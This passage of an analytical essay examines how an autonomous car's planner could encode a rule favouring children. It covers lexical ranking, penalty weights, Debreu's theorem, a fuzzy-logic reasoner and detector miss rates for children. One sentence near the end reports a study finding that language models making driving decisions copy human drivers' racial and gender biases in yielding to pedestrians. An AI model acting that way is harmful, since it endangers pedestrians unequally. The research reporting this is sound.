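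The main practical difficulty is computing time. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested a planner from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenes. The planner replans every 100 milliseconds, and a single search took a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Three searches would take 84 milliseconds at the median length and 312 at the maximum.

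Searching in rank order can also miss the best plan. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, point out that the search for the top aim ignores all the others, so it may settle on a solution that is only locally best, which then limits the later searches. This caused the car to leave the road and stop in two of their 150 simulated scenes of normal driving. They also simulated a driver who cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. In all 15 variants, the step-by-step planner stayed behind the jam, although changing lanes would have ranked higher.

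They propose a single score whose weights become more unequal as the search goes on, so that it matches the ranking in the limit. The method did better in 13 of the 15 variants. But any real search has to stop before the limit, and theirs stopped after 480 steps. By their formula, the top rule then had only about 2.2 times the weight of the next one. With child and adult risk weighted in that ratio, the car in the test case would swerve towards two adults but brake for three. The method improves the search for a good path, but at that setting it is far from fully encoding the child rule.

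### Large penalties in practice

The Torc planner does only one search per cycle. It sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gives each tier a much larger penalty than the one below. Only physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Avoiding collisions is a soft constraint with the largest penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that this produces a bias towards the higher tiers and not a true ranking, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. The penalty of −100 in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) is also finite.

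The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the car can shift its path gradually, and each unit of child risk *x* that it accepts saves *k* units of adult risk. With a linear penalty of weight *w*, the score is *wx* − *kx*, which is lowest at *x* = 0 whenever *w* is greater than *k*. The Torc planner squares its violations, so the score becomes *wx*² − *kx*, which is lowest at *x* = *k*/(2*w*). With *k* = 1 and *w* = 1,000, the car accepts a child risk of 0.0005. Raising *w* reduces this risk but never brings it to zero. The engineers chose squares because their solver worked much more reliably with them.

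The ordinary penalty needs only a finite weight, but that weight depends on *k*, which changes as the car and the people around it move. In a second paper, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which weights reproduce a ranking in a given planning problem, provided the problem is convex (so that it has no misleading local solutions). They then tested how long such weights stay correct. No single set of weights worked at every sampled moment of any simulated episode. In the one episode they sampled every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 sets were still correct at the next sample, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds.

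Calculating the correct weights also requires solving the ranked problem first, which the weights were supposed to avoid. Making the top weight very large doesn't solve this. In two types of scene, the usual weights of 1,000, 100 and 10 failed because the lowest tier needed at least 89. The equivalent mistake for the child rule would be to give the child a huge weight but the adult a weight too small to outweigh a smooth ride.

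### Any loss for any gain

Lexical priority has none of these problems with weights, but it has a moral one. Suppose the car has slowed so much that the child will probably survive on either path:

- Path A has a child risk of 0.010 and no adult risk.
- Path B has a child risk of 0.009 and is certain to kill an adult.

Under lexical priority, the car takes B, killing an adult to reduce the child's risk by one in a thousand. It would take B even if a hundred adults were going to die. The hard constraint with ε at 0.10 permits both paths, so the car takes A, where no adult dies. The penalty gives A a score of 0.010*w* and B a score of 0.009*w* + 1. The car takes the path with the lower score, so it takes B only if *w* is greater than 1,000.

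The adult's risk counts only when two paths pose exactly the same risk to the child. If risk is a continuous quantity, this almost never happens, so the second level of the ranking almost never affects the choice. John Rawls, who ranked principles of justice lexically in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that such an order could not be strictly correct in general, and that later principles would never come into play unless the earlier ones set limited requirements that people could fully meet. Many of NuTonomy's rules can be fully met. For example, a car that stays in its lane has a score of exactly 0. But "Minimise the risk to children" can rarely be fully met, because a car near a child can nearly always reduce the risk a little further.

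### Debreu's result

A weight of 1,000 is not enough if path B reduces the child's risk by only 0.0001. The weight must then be above 10,000, and for a reduction of 0.00001 it must be above 100,000. No finite weight is large enough for every pair of paths.

Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex formula would not solve this when both quantities are continuous. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that, in that case, no function that gives each option a single real number can reproduce a lexical ranking.

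To see why, suppose such a score existed, with lower scores for better paths. For any child risk *c* between 0 and 1, a path with child risk *c* and no adult risk must score lower than one with the same child risk and adult risk 1, so there is a gap between the two scores. If *c*′ is a higher child risk, every path with child risk *c*′ must score higher than every path with child risk *c*, so the whole gap for *c*′ lies above the gap for *c*. Each possible child risk therefore has its own gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap.

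Every gap contains a fraction, such as 3/7, and since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But only the fractions can be put in a numbered list, so there are fewer of them than real numbers between 0 and 1, and the score can't exist.

The proof applies to any formula whose output is one real number, including a curved function or a neural network. A car trained to maximise a single reward therefore can't represent the child rule as a lexical ranking of continuous risks. A program can still follow the ranking if it keeps child risk and adult risk as two separate numbers and compares them in order. Debreu's result is also consistent with the finding that suitable weights often exist for one planning problem, because it only rules out a single score that is right for every possible pair of paths.

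### Counting risk in steps

The proof fails if child risk can take only certain values. Suppose the planner measures it in steps of δ, and the adult loss is at most 1. If two paths have different child risks, the risks differ by at least δ, so the penalties differ by at least *w*δ. If *w* is above 1/δ, this gap is more than 1, and no difference in adult loss can reverse the order. If the child risks are equal, so are the penalties, and the path with the lower adult loss ranks higher. Any weight above 1/δ therefore reproduces the ranking exactly. If as many as *N* adults could die, the weight has to be above *N*/δ.

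Halder and colleagues use this idea in a working planner. They divide the violation of each rule into a limited number of levels and reserve a separate block of binary digits for each rule, with the most important rule first. With child and adult risk both measured in steps of 0.001, each needs ten binary digits, and the score is

score = 1,024 × (child risk in steps) + (adult risk in steps).

In the test case, braking scores 1,024 × 900, or 921,600, and swerving scores 950. Path A scores 10,240 and path B scores 10,216, so the car still takes B. An ordinary search for the lowest score now gives the same answer as the ranking, and the planner doesn't have to search once for each rule.

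Every computer already stores numbers in steps, but the steps are too small to help much. Just below 1, an ordinary 64-bit number changes in steps of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the weight would have to be around 10¹⁶. A score of that size has no decimal places left for the adult's risk. Halder and colleagues avoid this by using whole numbers, which software can make as long as necessary.

They chose steps partly because they think lexical priority is too sensitive to tiny differences. In their example, an option with violations of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second beats one with 3.006 and 2, although nobody would care about the difference on the first rule. Larger steps remove this problem for paths A and B. If δ is 0.05, both child risks fall in the lowest step above zero, so they count as equal and the car takes A. In the test case, it still swerves towards one adult with any weight above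 20, and towards ten with any weight above 200. Steps this large also make sense if the car can't estimate risk more precisely.

But steps create sharp cutoffs, just as the hard constraint does. With δ at 0.05, child risks of 0.051 and 0.099 count as equal, so the car would ignore a difference of almost five percentage points and let the adult's risk decide. Child risks of 0.049 and 0.051 fall in different steps, so the car would sacrifice an adult over a difference of 0.2 percentage points. When ignoring a difference within a step reverses the original ranking, Halder and colleagues call it order inversion. In their tests on 10,000 randomly generated problems, finer steps brought the results closer to the original ranking, but for the child rule, fine enough steps make the car choose path B again.

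### Whether a believer would accept the results

An engineer can therefore encode the child rule in full. Choosing from a short list of paths takes a two-stage comparison, and a continuous search takes either several searches per cycle or a score based on steps. The greater drawback is that the rule gives adults' safety no weight whenever paths differ by even one step in a child's risk.

Anyone who sincerely believes in the rule has to accept some of these consequences, including that the car would swerve towards a hundred adults to spare a child. Someone who rejects that swerve sees sparing the child as a prima facie duty, one that other duties can outweigh, and a finite weight may suit that view better than a ranking.

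Path B is different because a believer in the rule can reject it without giving up "always". To spare a child usually means to save the child from serious danger, and reducing a risk from 0.010 to 0.009 does not do that. On this view, lexical priority fully encodes a different rule, "always minimise the risk to children". Hardly any parent follows that rule, since parents drive their children to visit friends even though staying at home would be slightly safer.

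The believer could instead ask for a narrower rule, such as swerving whenever that cuts the child's risk by at least 0.50 and otherwise taking the path with the fewest expected deaths. Under this rule, which is just as easy to program, the car swerves in the test case with any number of adults, and it rejects path B. It brakes when there is another child on the pavement, but swerves in the case with the wall, where swerving cuts the risk to children by exactly 0.50.

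That last answer would change if the wall were very slightly more dangerous for the passenger. In this case the car would swerve anyway, because fewer people would be expected to die. But with ten adults on the pavement, the car would swerve into them for a cut in risk of 0.50 and not for a cut of 0.49. People accept sharp limits in law, such as the minimum driving age, because everyone knows where they are and courts can apply them. They may be less willing to accept one that decides whether ten people die, especially when the car's estimate of the risk could easily be wrong by more than 0.01. Fuzzy scoring can make the change more gradual, but the car will then sometimes depart from the rule.

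## Encoding the rule in part with fuzzy thresholds

Fuzzy logic replaces sharp limits with gradual ones. An ordinary program classifies a person as either a child or not, so if the limit is 18, the classification changes on the person's 18th birthday. In a fuzzy set, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, a person can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes these numbers as degrees of truth. A curve called a membership function gives the degree for each age.

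Narayanan uses two such curves for a pedestrian's age in the reasoner he published in 2019:

- "Young" is 1 up to the age of 20, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 30.
- "Not young" is 0 up to the age of 20, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 50.

A 25-year-old therefore belongs to "young" to degree 0.5 and to "not young" to degree 0.17. The 5-year-old and the 17-year-old from the earlier comparison are both fully young, but so is a 20-year-old, whom hardly anyone would call a child. Assadi and Inverardi instead use Zadeh's curve for "young", on which a 25-year-old is still fully young and a 30-year-old is young to degree 0.5. On Narayanan's curve, a 30-year-old isn't young at all. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either curve, so an engineer has to choose.

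### Narayanan's reasoner, step by step

Narayanan designed his system mainly to decide when a car may take control from a human driver. One module evaluates whether taking control is right or wrong in terms of duty, and another evaluates whether the consequences are good or bad, including the effect on the driver's autonomy. A controller combines the two evaluations. He then adapted this design to a dilemma that is almost the same as the test case.

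The adapted reasoner has three inputs: the risk of death if the car goes straight, the risk of death if it swerves, and the age of the person ahead. Both risks are on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk is fully low up to 2 and fully high from 3, so the reasoner treats 3 and 10 alike. The reasoner has no input for the age or number of people on the pavement.

Each part of the system has two rules:

- Right/wrong module: if the risk is high ahead and low for swerving, swerving is right. If the risk is low ahead and high for swerving, swerving is wrong.
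- Good/bad module: if the person ahead is young, avoiding action is good. If the person is not young, avoiding action is bad.
- Controller: if the death risk is high and avoiding action is good, brake and swerve. If the death risk is low and avoiding action is bad, brake and go straight on.

The controller's "death risk" is the output of the right/wrong module. Narayanan words the rule about older people more cautiously: if the person is not young, failing to avoid them "is not bad", which would only permit the car to go straight on. But the module's output has just two categories, "avoid is good" and "avoid is bad", and the published numbers for older people fit the second, so in the program the rule counts against avoiding them.

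Narayanan built the reasoner in MATLAB, and MathWorks' *Fuzzy Inference Process* sets out how the software gets from inputs to an output:

1. It finds the degree to which each input belongs to each category.
2. For a rule with "and" in it, it takes the smallest of the degrees. If one condition holds to degree 0.9 and the other to 0.3, the rule has a strength of 0.3.
3. It cuts off the rule's output curve at that height.
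4. It lays the cut curves over one another and keeps the highest value at each point.
5. It turns the combined shape into one number, which is the defuzzification step.

For the last step, Narayanan uses the centroid, the average of all points *x* on the output scale weighted by the height *μ*(*x*) of the shape:

centroid = Σ *μ*(*x*) *x* / Σ *μ*(*x*).

MathWorks' *Defuzzification Methods* compares the centroid to the point at which a flat plate in the shape of the output curve would balance. In the controller, a higher score favours swerving. The output curve for going straight on is a hump centred on 3, and the one for swerving is a hump centred on 7. Both rules always apply to some degree, so the final score can only fall between about 3.8 and 6.6.

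### Three cases worked through

Suppose 9 stands for a path on which somebody will probably die and 1 for a safe path. The published curves are enough to calculate the outcome in each case below.

A child of 5 is in the road and the pavement is empty. The risk is high for going straight on and low for swerving, so the rule that swerving is right applies at full strength, and the right/wrong module gives 7.77. The child counts as fully young, so the good/bad module gives 6.97. In the controller, 7.77 counts as a high death risk to degree 0.97, and 6.97 counts as "avoid is good" to degree 0.92. The swerving rule has a strength of 0.92, the smaller of the two degrees, and the rule for going straight on has a strength of 0.08. The balance point of the combined shape is about 6.57.

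In the test case, there is an adult on the pavement, so both risks are 9. The right/wrong module then gives 5.5, which the controller counts as high to degree 0.5 and low to degree 0.5. The child's age now decides which rule is stronger. The swerving rule has a strength of 0.5 and the rule for going straight on has 0.16, which gives a score of about 5.96.

In the last example, a 50-year-old replaces the child and both risks stay at 9. The good/bad module's output drops to 3.54. The strength of the swerving rule falls to 0.22, that of the other rule rises to 0.5, and the score is about 4.5.

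Anyone who wants to favour children would put the three cases in this order. But somebody still has to choose the score at which the car swerves. Narayanan ran a simulation in which the three inputs rose and fell at different rates, took 26 samples, and set the threshold at their median score of 6.02. With that threshold, the car swerves for the child only when the pavement is empty. In the test case it goes straight on and very probably kills the child, as it would the 50-year-old.

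The median is a strange choice for a moral threshold, because it splits the samples roughly in half whatever the scores mean. A simulation with more children or more empty pavements would have had a different median. If the threshold were 5.5, the middle of the scale, the car would swerve for the child in the test case and go straight on for the 50-year-old. So a statistic from 26 simulated samples determines whether the reasoner follows the child rule in the case Narayanan adapted it for.

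### The rule that is missing

When both risks are high, neither of the right/wrong module's rules applies, so the 5.5 in the test case does not come from any moral principle. According to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions*, when no rule applies the software can set the output to the middle of its range, here (1 + 10)/2. That page covers newer versions of MATLAB than the one Narayanan used, but his published results contain the same number. The module also gives 5.5 when both risks are low, so a child of 5 scores 5.96 whether both paths are deadly or both are harmless.

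Engineers normally treat this default as a warning. In *Fuzzy controller warning solving*, Chak (2022) told a MATLAB user who kept getting it that "your fuzzy system is not designed properly". In a later answer, *No rules fired for Output 1*, he reproduced the problem with an input that fell in a gap between two categories. Narayanan's inputs do belong to categories, because a risk of 9 is fully high, but his module has no rule for two high risks at once.

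That combination, in which both risks are high, is the dilemma itself. Narayanan calls his principles uncontroversial, and the two in the right/wrong module are, but only because they cover cases in which one path is plainly safer. To fill the gap, somebody would have to add a rule saying whether swerving is right or wrong when both risks are high, and people disagree about that.

Narayanan handled the midpoint better in the system for taking control from a driver. He sorted 308 simulated samples into three classes: 227 with no moral reason to take over, 61 with a reason, and 20 in a "grey state" with scores from 5 to 5.99. The rule he derived for the grey state applies when both modules give exactly 5.5. The dilemma version has no grey class, though a score of 5.96 would have fallen within that range. The engineers could not have used a grey class to decide where the car should steer, but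 they could have seen from it that their principles didn't settle the case.

### The rules learned from the samples

Narayanan then gave the 26 samples to NNge, a program that groups similar samples and describes each group by ranges of values. It produced three rules, which are easier to follow with names:

- Over-30 rule: if the person ahead is at least 30.1 years old, the right/wrong output is between 3.23 and 7.77, and the good/bad output is between 3.54 and 3.94, brake and go straight on.
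- Safe-swerve rule: if the risk ahead is at least 3.6, the person is between 0.2 and 20 years old, the right/wrong output is at least 7.71, and the good/bad output is at least 6.96, brake and swerve.
- Deadly-swerve rule: if the risk of swerving is at least 7.92, the person is between 2.6 and 24.9 years old, the right/wrong output is between 3.25 and 5.5, and the good/bad output is at least 6.3, brake and go straight on.

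The deadly-swerve rule covers the test case and agrees with the score of 5.96. Narayanan presents it as a modification of the safe-swerve rule. He concludes that the reasoner captures the idea that it is always better to swerve than hit a child "to some extent but not to every extent". (The printed sentence has the car swerving "to hit a child", presumably a slip.)

The over-30 rule is more worrying. The range from 3.23 to 7.77 covers every output the right/wrong module can produce, and a higher number means that swerving is right. Narayanan misreads the range as a moderate to high risk of death from swerving. The good/bad output is also within the stated limits for everyone over 30, so the rule amounts to "if the person ahead is over 30, go straight on". A car that followed it would hit a 50-year-old even with an empty pavement beside it.

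Narayanan insists that age should matter only when somebody will be hurt whatever the car does, and that he is not giving cars permission to run over older pedestrians. But the over-30 rule does not require that harm be unavoidable. The reasoner's score for a 50-year-old beside an empty pavement is about 6.04, almost exactly at the cutoff, so a slightly different simulation could have produced a different rule.

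Together, the learned rules make age irrelevant in the test case but decisive when the pavement is empty, even though there is no reason to consider it then.

### Three things a degree can mean

A degree of 0.5 could describe how far someone counts as a child, how certain the car's sensor readings are, or how much childhood should weigh against another person's life. These are easy to confuse in a fuzzy system because all three are numbers between 0 and 1.

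"Child" is a vague word. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness, where some people are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but our language doesn't specify an exact number of hairs. Better measurement doesn't settle borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about obesity, where we eventually suspect that our uncertainty comes from the concept rather than our limited means of testing. Similarly, a birth certificate can show that someone is 17 years and 200 days old without settling whether she is a child.

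According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, the mathematician Émile Borel thought that vague words leave speakers room to apply them differently, and he proposed representing this variation with probabilities. An engineer following Borel could base the curve for "young" on a survey. If half the respondents called a 25-year-old young, the age of 25 would get a degree of 0.5. Narayanan doesn't give a source for his curve.

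The sensors' uncertainty about who is ahead is different from the degree to which a person counts as young. Suppose the car can't tell whether the person ahead is a child of 5 or an adult of 40, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the software averages the ages, the reasoner receives 22.5, which is young to degree 0.75, although the person is either 5 or 40. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate this difference with clothes. In winter, a person is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but a sundress makes her fully dressed, while any number of socks hardly makes her dressed at all.

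Even when a child is certainly 5, how much their age should count is still an open moral question. In the scoring planner, this weight was *w*. MATLAB lets engineers multiply the strength of each fuzzy rule by a weight from 0 to 1, so in principle they can set the moral weight separately from the curve that defines "young".

In Narayanan's reasoner, the effect of a weight depends greatly on which rule it is applied to. If an engineer cuts the weight of "if the person ahead is young, avoiding action is good" from 1 to 0.1, the module's output for a 5-year-old falls only from 6.97 to about 6.3. This is because no other rule in that module applies, and lowering the top of a curve hardly moves its balance point.

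Halving the weight of the controller's rule for going straight on has a much larger effect. With the cutoff for swerving still at 6.02, the child's score in the test case rises from 5.96 to about 6.42, while the 50-year-old's rises only to about 5.0. The car would then swerve for the child but not for the adult, as a supporter of the child rule would want.

But it would also swerve if there were ten adults on the pavement, or another child, since the reasoner has no input for them. In the five cases used earlier to compare readings of the rule, the published reasoner swerves for the child only when the pavement is empty. It brakes in a straight line in the other four. In the case with the wall, it does so because a 0.40 risk to the passenger already counts as fully high. These results are closest to the bystander reading. With the one weight halved, the car swerves in all five cases, as it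 would under the literal reading.

### Objections to degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be half-true and half-false at once (Williamson 2016), whereas traditional logic treats every statement as either true or false. One attraction of fuzzy logic is its answer to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap, but repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain. Similarly, nobody stops being young overnight, yet an 80-year-old is not young. On Narayanan's curve, each day between the ages of 20 and 30 makes "she is young" less true by about 0.0003, so no single day matters much.

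A common objection is that fuzzy logic gives the wrong results when it combines statements. Suppose two sisters aged 25 and 26 are young to degrees 0.5 and 0.4, and someone claims that the elder is young and the younger is not. If "not" means 1 minus the degree, the two parts of the claim have degrees of 0.4 and 0.5, and taking the minimum makes the whole claim true to degree 0.4. Yet the claim is absurd, because any meaning of "young" that applies to the elder sister must also apply to the younger one.

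*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory and supervaluationism as the other popular accounts of vagueness. On the epistemic theory, vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. No acceptable age limit for "young" includes the elder sister and leaves out the younger, so the claim about them is correctly false on supervaluationism.

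An engineer could use this idea to apply the child rule only to people who are children on every reasonable definition. If reasonable age limits ran from 12 to 18, the 5-year-old would qualify and the 17-year-old would not. This needs one comparison of ages and no curve.

Critics also object to the precision of the degrees, since it's hard to see why a 25-year-old should be young to degree 0.5 instead of 0.48. Narayanan's curve also has a sharp boundary at 20, where people stop being fully young. Another arises because the car must either swerve or go straight. With the cut at 5.5 and both paths deadly, it would swerve to spare anyone under about 26 but not anyone older, so a one-day difference in age could again decide whom it hits.

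These objections do not rule out fuzzy curves, because an engineer can use them as a scoring method without believing that anything is half-true. But how the degrees combine still affects what the car does. In the test case, the swerving rule has a strength of 0.5 for the child of 5, and it would have the same strength for a 25-year-old, because the minimum depends only on the weakest condition.

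### Narayanan's defence

Narayanan argues for a fuzzy reasoner mainly because it isn't hard-wired. Designers supply a few general principles and curves, and the system generates its own data by simulation and learns more specific rules from them. He calls this "autometric" and argues that it reduces the danger of the system learning people's prejudices.

Narayanan also argues that such a system can give reasons for its decisions. In his 2023 review, he says that people may disagree with what the car does in a dilemma but should not doubt that it made a "transparent and reasoned" moral judgement. He expects critics to complain of "ethics by numbers", and replies that machines work with numbers, so a numerical ethics may be the only kind they can have.

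The claim about transparency is largely right. Anyone with the published curves can trace how the child's score of 5.96 was calculated, which would be far harder with a large neural network. In the test case, though, few parents would accept the explanation as a reason: no right/wrong rule applied, the software filled in the midpoint, and the score ended up 0.06 below the median of a simulation.

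It can also be hard to tell which principle had the most influence. When Narayanan analysed the 308 samples from the system for taking control, one statistical method linked the final score more closely to the right/wrong module, while another ranked the good/bad module as the most influential.

The claim that the system isn't hard-wired is much weaker. People chose the curves, the principles and the method for making the cut, and the same inputs always produce the same score. Simulation can't remove a bias already in the curves. The upper age limit of 20 in the safe-swerve rule, for instance, matches the point where the curve for "young" begins to fall.

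The rule that swerving is good if the person ahead is young is also controversial, because German law forbids weighing people by age. Węgrzyn, in *Towards Improving the Decision-Making Process of Artificial Intelligence Devices…*, acknowledges this restriction but still recommends fuzzy logic. He argues that neither option in a true dilemma is superior, so a fixed ranking would misrepresent the dilemma. He suggests modelling the decision-maker's preferences with fuzzy sets but doesn't build such a system. If neither option is superior, it is hard to see what fuzzy preferences would add, because the car must still take one path.

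### Later fuzzy systems

Seven years after Narayanan's paper, Assadi and Inverardi wrote that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored". They wrongly list his work among studies that lack defuzzification, although each of his modules defuzzifies its output using the centroid. But they are right about validation, because Narayanan drew his 26 samples from his own simulation and did not compare the results with anyone's moral judgement.

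Their own example is the care robot that must decide whether to open the curtains for an undressed user. It estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each has three categories, and the procedure covers all 81 combinations, so it has no gap like the one in Narayanan's right/wrong module.

Choosing the threshold is still a problem. In their illustration, the distress score is 0.635, just above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. Their formula averages typical values of 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, weighted by the strength of each rule. If only the rules for medium and high distress apply, a score of 0.635 means that medium distress has 55% of the total strength and high distress 45%. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the typical values for medium and high distress, the robot would leave the curtains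 closed.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation…*, focus on finding mistakes. They turn a set of fuzzy rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and conclusions and bars stand for the rules that connect them. Each circle has a degree of truth, and each bar has a separate certainty factor for confidence in the rule. To get a conclusion's degree of truth, the method multiplies the lowest degree among its conditions by the rule's certainty factor.

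By tracing how rules set one another off in this diagram, Dyoub and Lisi look for four kinds of structural error:

- incompleteness, such as a condition that no other rule can supply or a conclusion that leads nowhere
- inconsistency, where rules lead to contradictory conclusions
- circularity, where rules depend on one another in a loop
- redundancy, where a rule adds nothing to the others.

The rules are then compared with a reference model agreed with experts. The example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot uses the severity of her illness and her mental condition to estimate the risk to her, then either accepts the refusal or tries again, now or later.

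The rules passed all the structural checks, but the comparison with the reference model showed that they left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi added this factor and then ran two numerical tests, each requiring the expected conclusion to reach a degree above 0.70. One gave 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and passed, while the other gave 0.64 and failed. So the checks found faults even in a small example that the researchers had written themselves. They had programmed only the part that estimates risk and were still working on the rest.

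The structural checks they describe would probably not have found the gap in Narayanan's module. Each condition is available as an input or from another module, and each conclusion is used, so the diagram would look complete. A comparison with experts would have exposed the gap at once, because they would have had to write down what the car should do when both paths are deadly, and they might well have disagreed.

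### Testing how far a program encodes the rule

Without reading a program's code, a tester can measure how far it encodes the child rule. The simplest test is to swap the child for an adult and keep everything else the same. In this table, the risk ahead is 9 throughout, and the risk of swerving is 1 for a safe swerve and 9 for a deadly one.

| Person ahead | Score, safe swerve | Learned rule, safe swerve | Score, deadly swerve | Learned rule, deadly swerve |
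|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 6.57 | Swerve | 5.96 | Straight on |
| Youth of 17 | 6.57 | Swerve | 5.96 | Straight on |
| Adult of 25 | 6.5 | None applies | 5.6 | None applies |
| Adult of 50 | 6.04 | Straight on | 4.5 | Straight on |

When the swerve is deadly, swapping the child for the 50-year-old lowers the score by about 1.5 but does not change what the car does. A tester who looked only at the scores would therefore conclude that the reasoner gives children considerable priority, even though the car's behavior shows none.

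The next test varies one input and holds the others fixed. When both paths are deadly, the score stays at 5.96 up to age 20, then falls to about 5.6 at 25, 4.6 at 30 and 4.5 at 50. It never reaches 6.02, so the car does not swerve for anyone in the test case.

The score drops abruptly as the risk of swerving rises, although fuzzy curves are meant to make such changes gradual. For a child of 5 with a risk of 9 ahead, the score is 6.57 while the risk of swerving is no more than 2, and it is still about 6.5 just below 3. At 3 it falls to 5.96. The rule that swerving is right weakens between 2 and 3, but if no other rule in the module applies, even a very weak rule has nearly the same balance point. When the rule's strength reaches zero, the module uses the midpoint instead. As a result, the car will not swerve even when the risk is 9 ahead and only 3 on the pavement, whereas a planner with no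 preference for children would correctly swerve.

The tester should also look for situations that the learned rules don't cover. Narayanan's leave several gaps:

- No rule covers people between 24.9 and 30.1 years old.
- If a child of 5 is in the road and somebody will probably die if the car goes straight on, no rule applies when the risk of swerving is between 3 and 7.92.
- No rule covers a child under 2.6 when both risks are high.
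- If the swerve is safe, the reasoner favours swerving for a child as soon as the risk ahead is above 2, but the safe-swerve rule applies only from 3.6.

Some of these limits probably have no moral meaning. The age limit of 2.6, for example, may just be the age of the youngest child in the relevant samples. A nearest-neighbour program can still assign an uncovered case to the closest rule, but then the written rules no longer explain the decision. More samples would cover most of the missing cases. A computer could easily run all 10,000 combinations of two whole-number risks from 1 to 10 and an age from 1 to 100.

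With enough runs, a tester can express "to some extent" as a percentage. For a child of 5 with a risk of 9 ahead, the published reasoner swerves when the risk of swerving is between 1 and 3. That covers 2 of the 9 units on the scale, or about 22% of the range in which the literal reading requires a swerve. Moving the cutoff from 6.02 to 5.5 raises the figure to 100%. Neither percentage is the share of real emergencies in which the car would swerve, because some risks are much more common on the road than others.

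The score also depends on which reading of the rule the tester treats as correct. Under the bystander reading, the car should stop swerving once the swerve would probably kill someone, which happens near the middle of the scale. By that standard, the published reasoner stops swerving too early, and the reasoner with the lower cut never stops.

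## Recognising a child and acting under uncertainty

Narayanan's reasoner takes the age of the person ahead as an input, and the planners in the earlier examples take exact risks, but a car on the road has to estimate both. Its detector draws a box around part of the camera image and attaches a class, such as "person", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Other software adds a distance, a speed and a predicted path. The car may also label the person a child, but it can only infer this from size, shape and movement.

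Suppose the car's software assigns a 90% probability that the shape ahead is a person and an 80% probability that such a person would be a child, and that braking would kill anyone there with probability 0.90. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, that braking kills a child. The probability was 0.90 in the test case because that case assumed no uncertainty about what was in front of the car.

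### How often detectors miss children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labelled each pedestrian by eye as a child or an adult, which gave 20,115 labels, 591 of them for children. The researchers measured each detector's miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to find. In the table, the first four detectors detect objects of many kinds, and the last four detect only pedestrians.

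| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The two detectors that were best at finding adults were also the most uneven, and they missed children about five times as often as adults. At night the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults, although the night images included only about 70 children.

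Li and colleagues suspect that size is the main cause, because children fill smaller boxes and detectors do badly on small boxes. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found the same bias in all 24 of the best methods it compared, and suggests two more possible causes. Children run, play and bend down, so their shapes vary more, and they are often in school when researchers collect street images. Only 3% of the pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled were children.

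These miss rates do not measure how often a robotaxi overlooks a child, because they come from single images and from research models that are now several years old. A robotaxi also has lidar and radar, and it sees the same child in many images a second. The extra images help less than they would if each were an independent chance to detect the child, because a child who is small and half-hidden in one image is usually still so in the next. With independent chances, a detector that missed 26% of children would miss the same child in five images running only about once in 800 tries. The test also left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall and those with much of their body hidden, so a child coming out from behind an SUV, like the girl in Santa Monica, is harder to detect than most of the children in the test.

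Later studies have looked at other differences between pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, and sorted the results by posture. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, with straight elbows, or seen from the side. A child crossing in front of a car is side-on to it, which should make her harder to detect, but if she is running, her legs are apart and her elbows bent, which should help.

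A car can also detect a pedestrian correctly and still treat them worse than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) finds that language models that make driving decisions can copy human drivers' racial and gender biases in giving way to pedestrians. Finding out how a car treats children would therefore require testing its decisions as well as its detector.

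### Estimating age from height and movement

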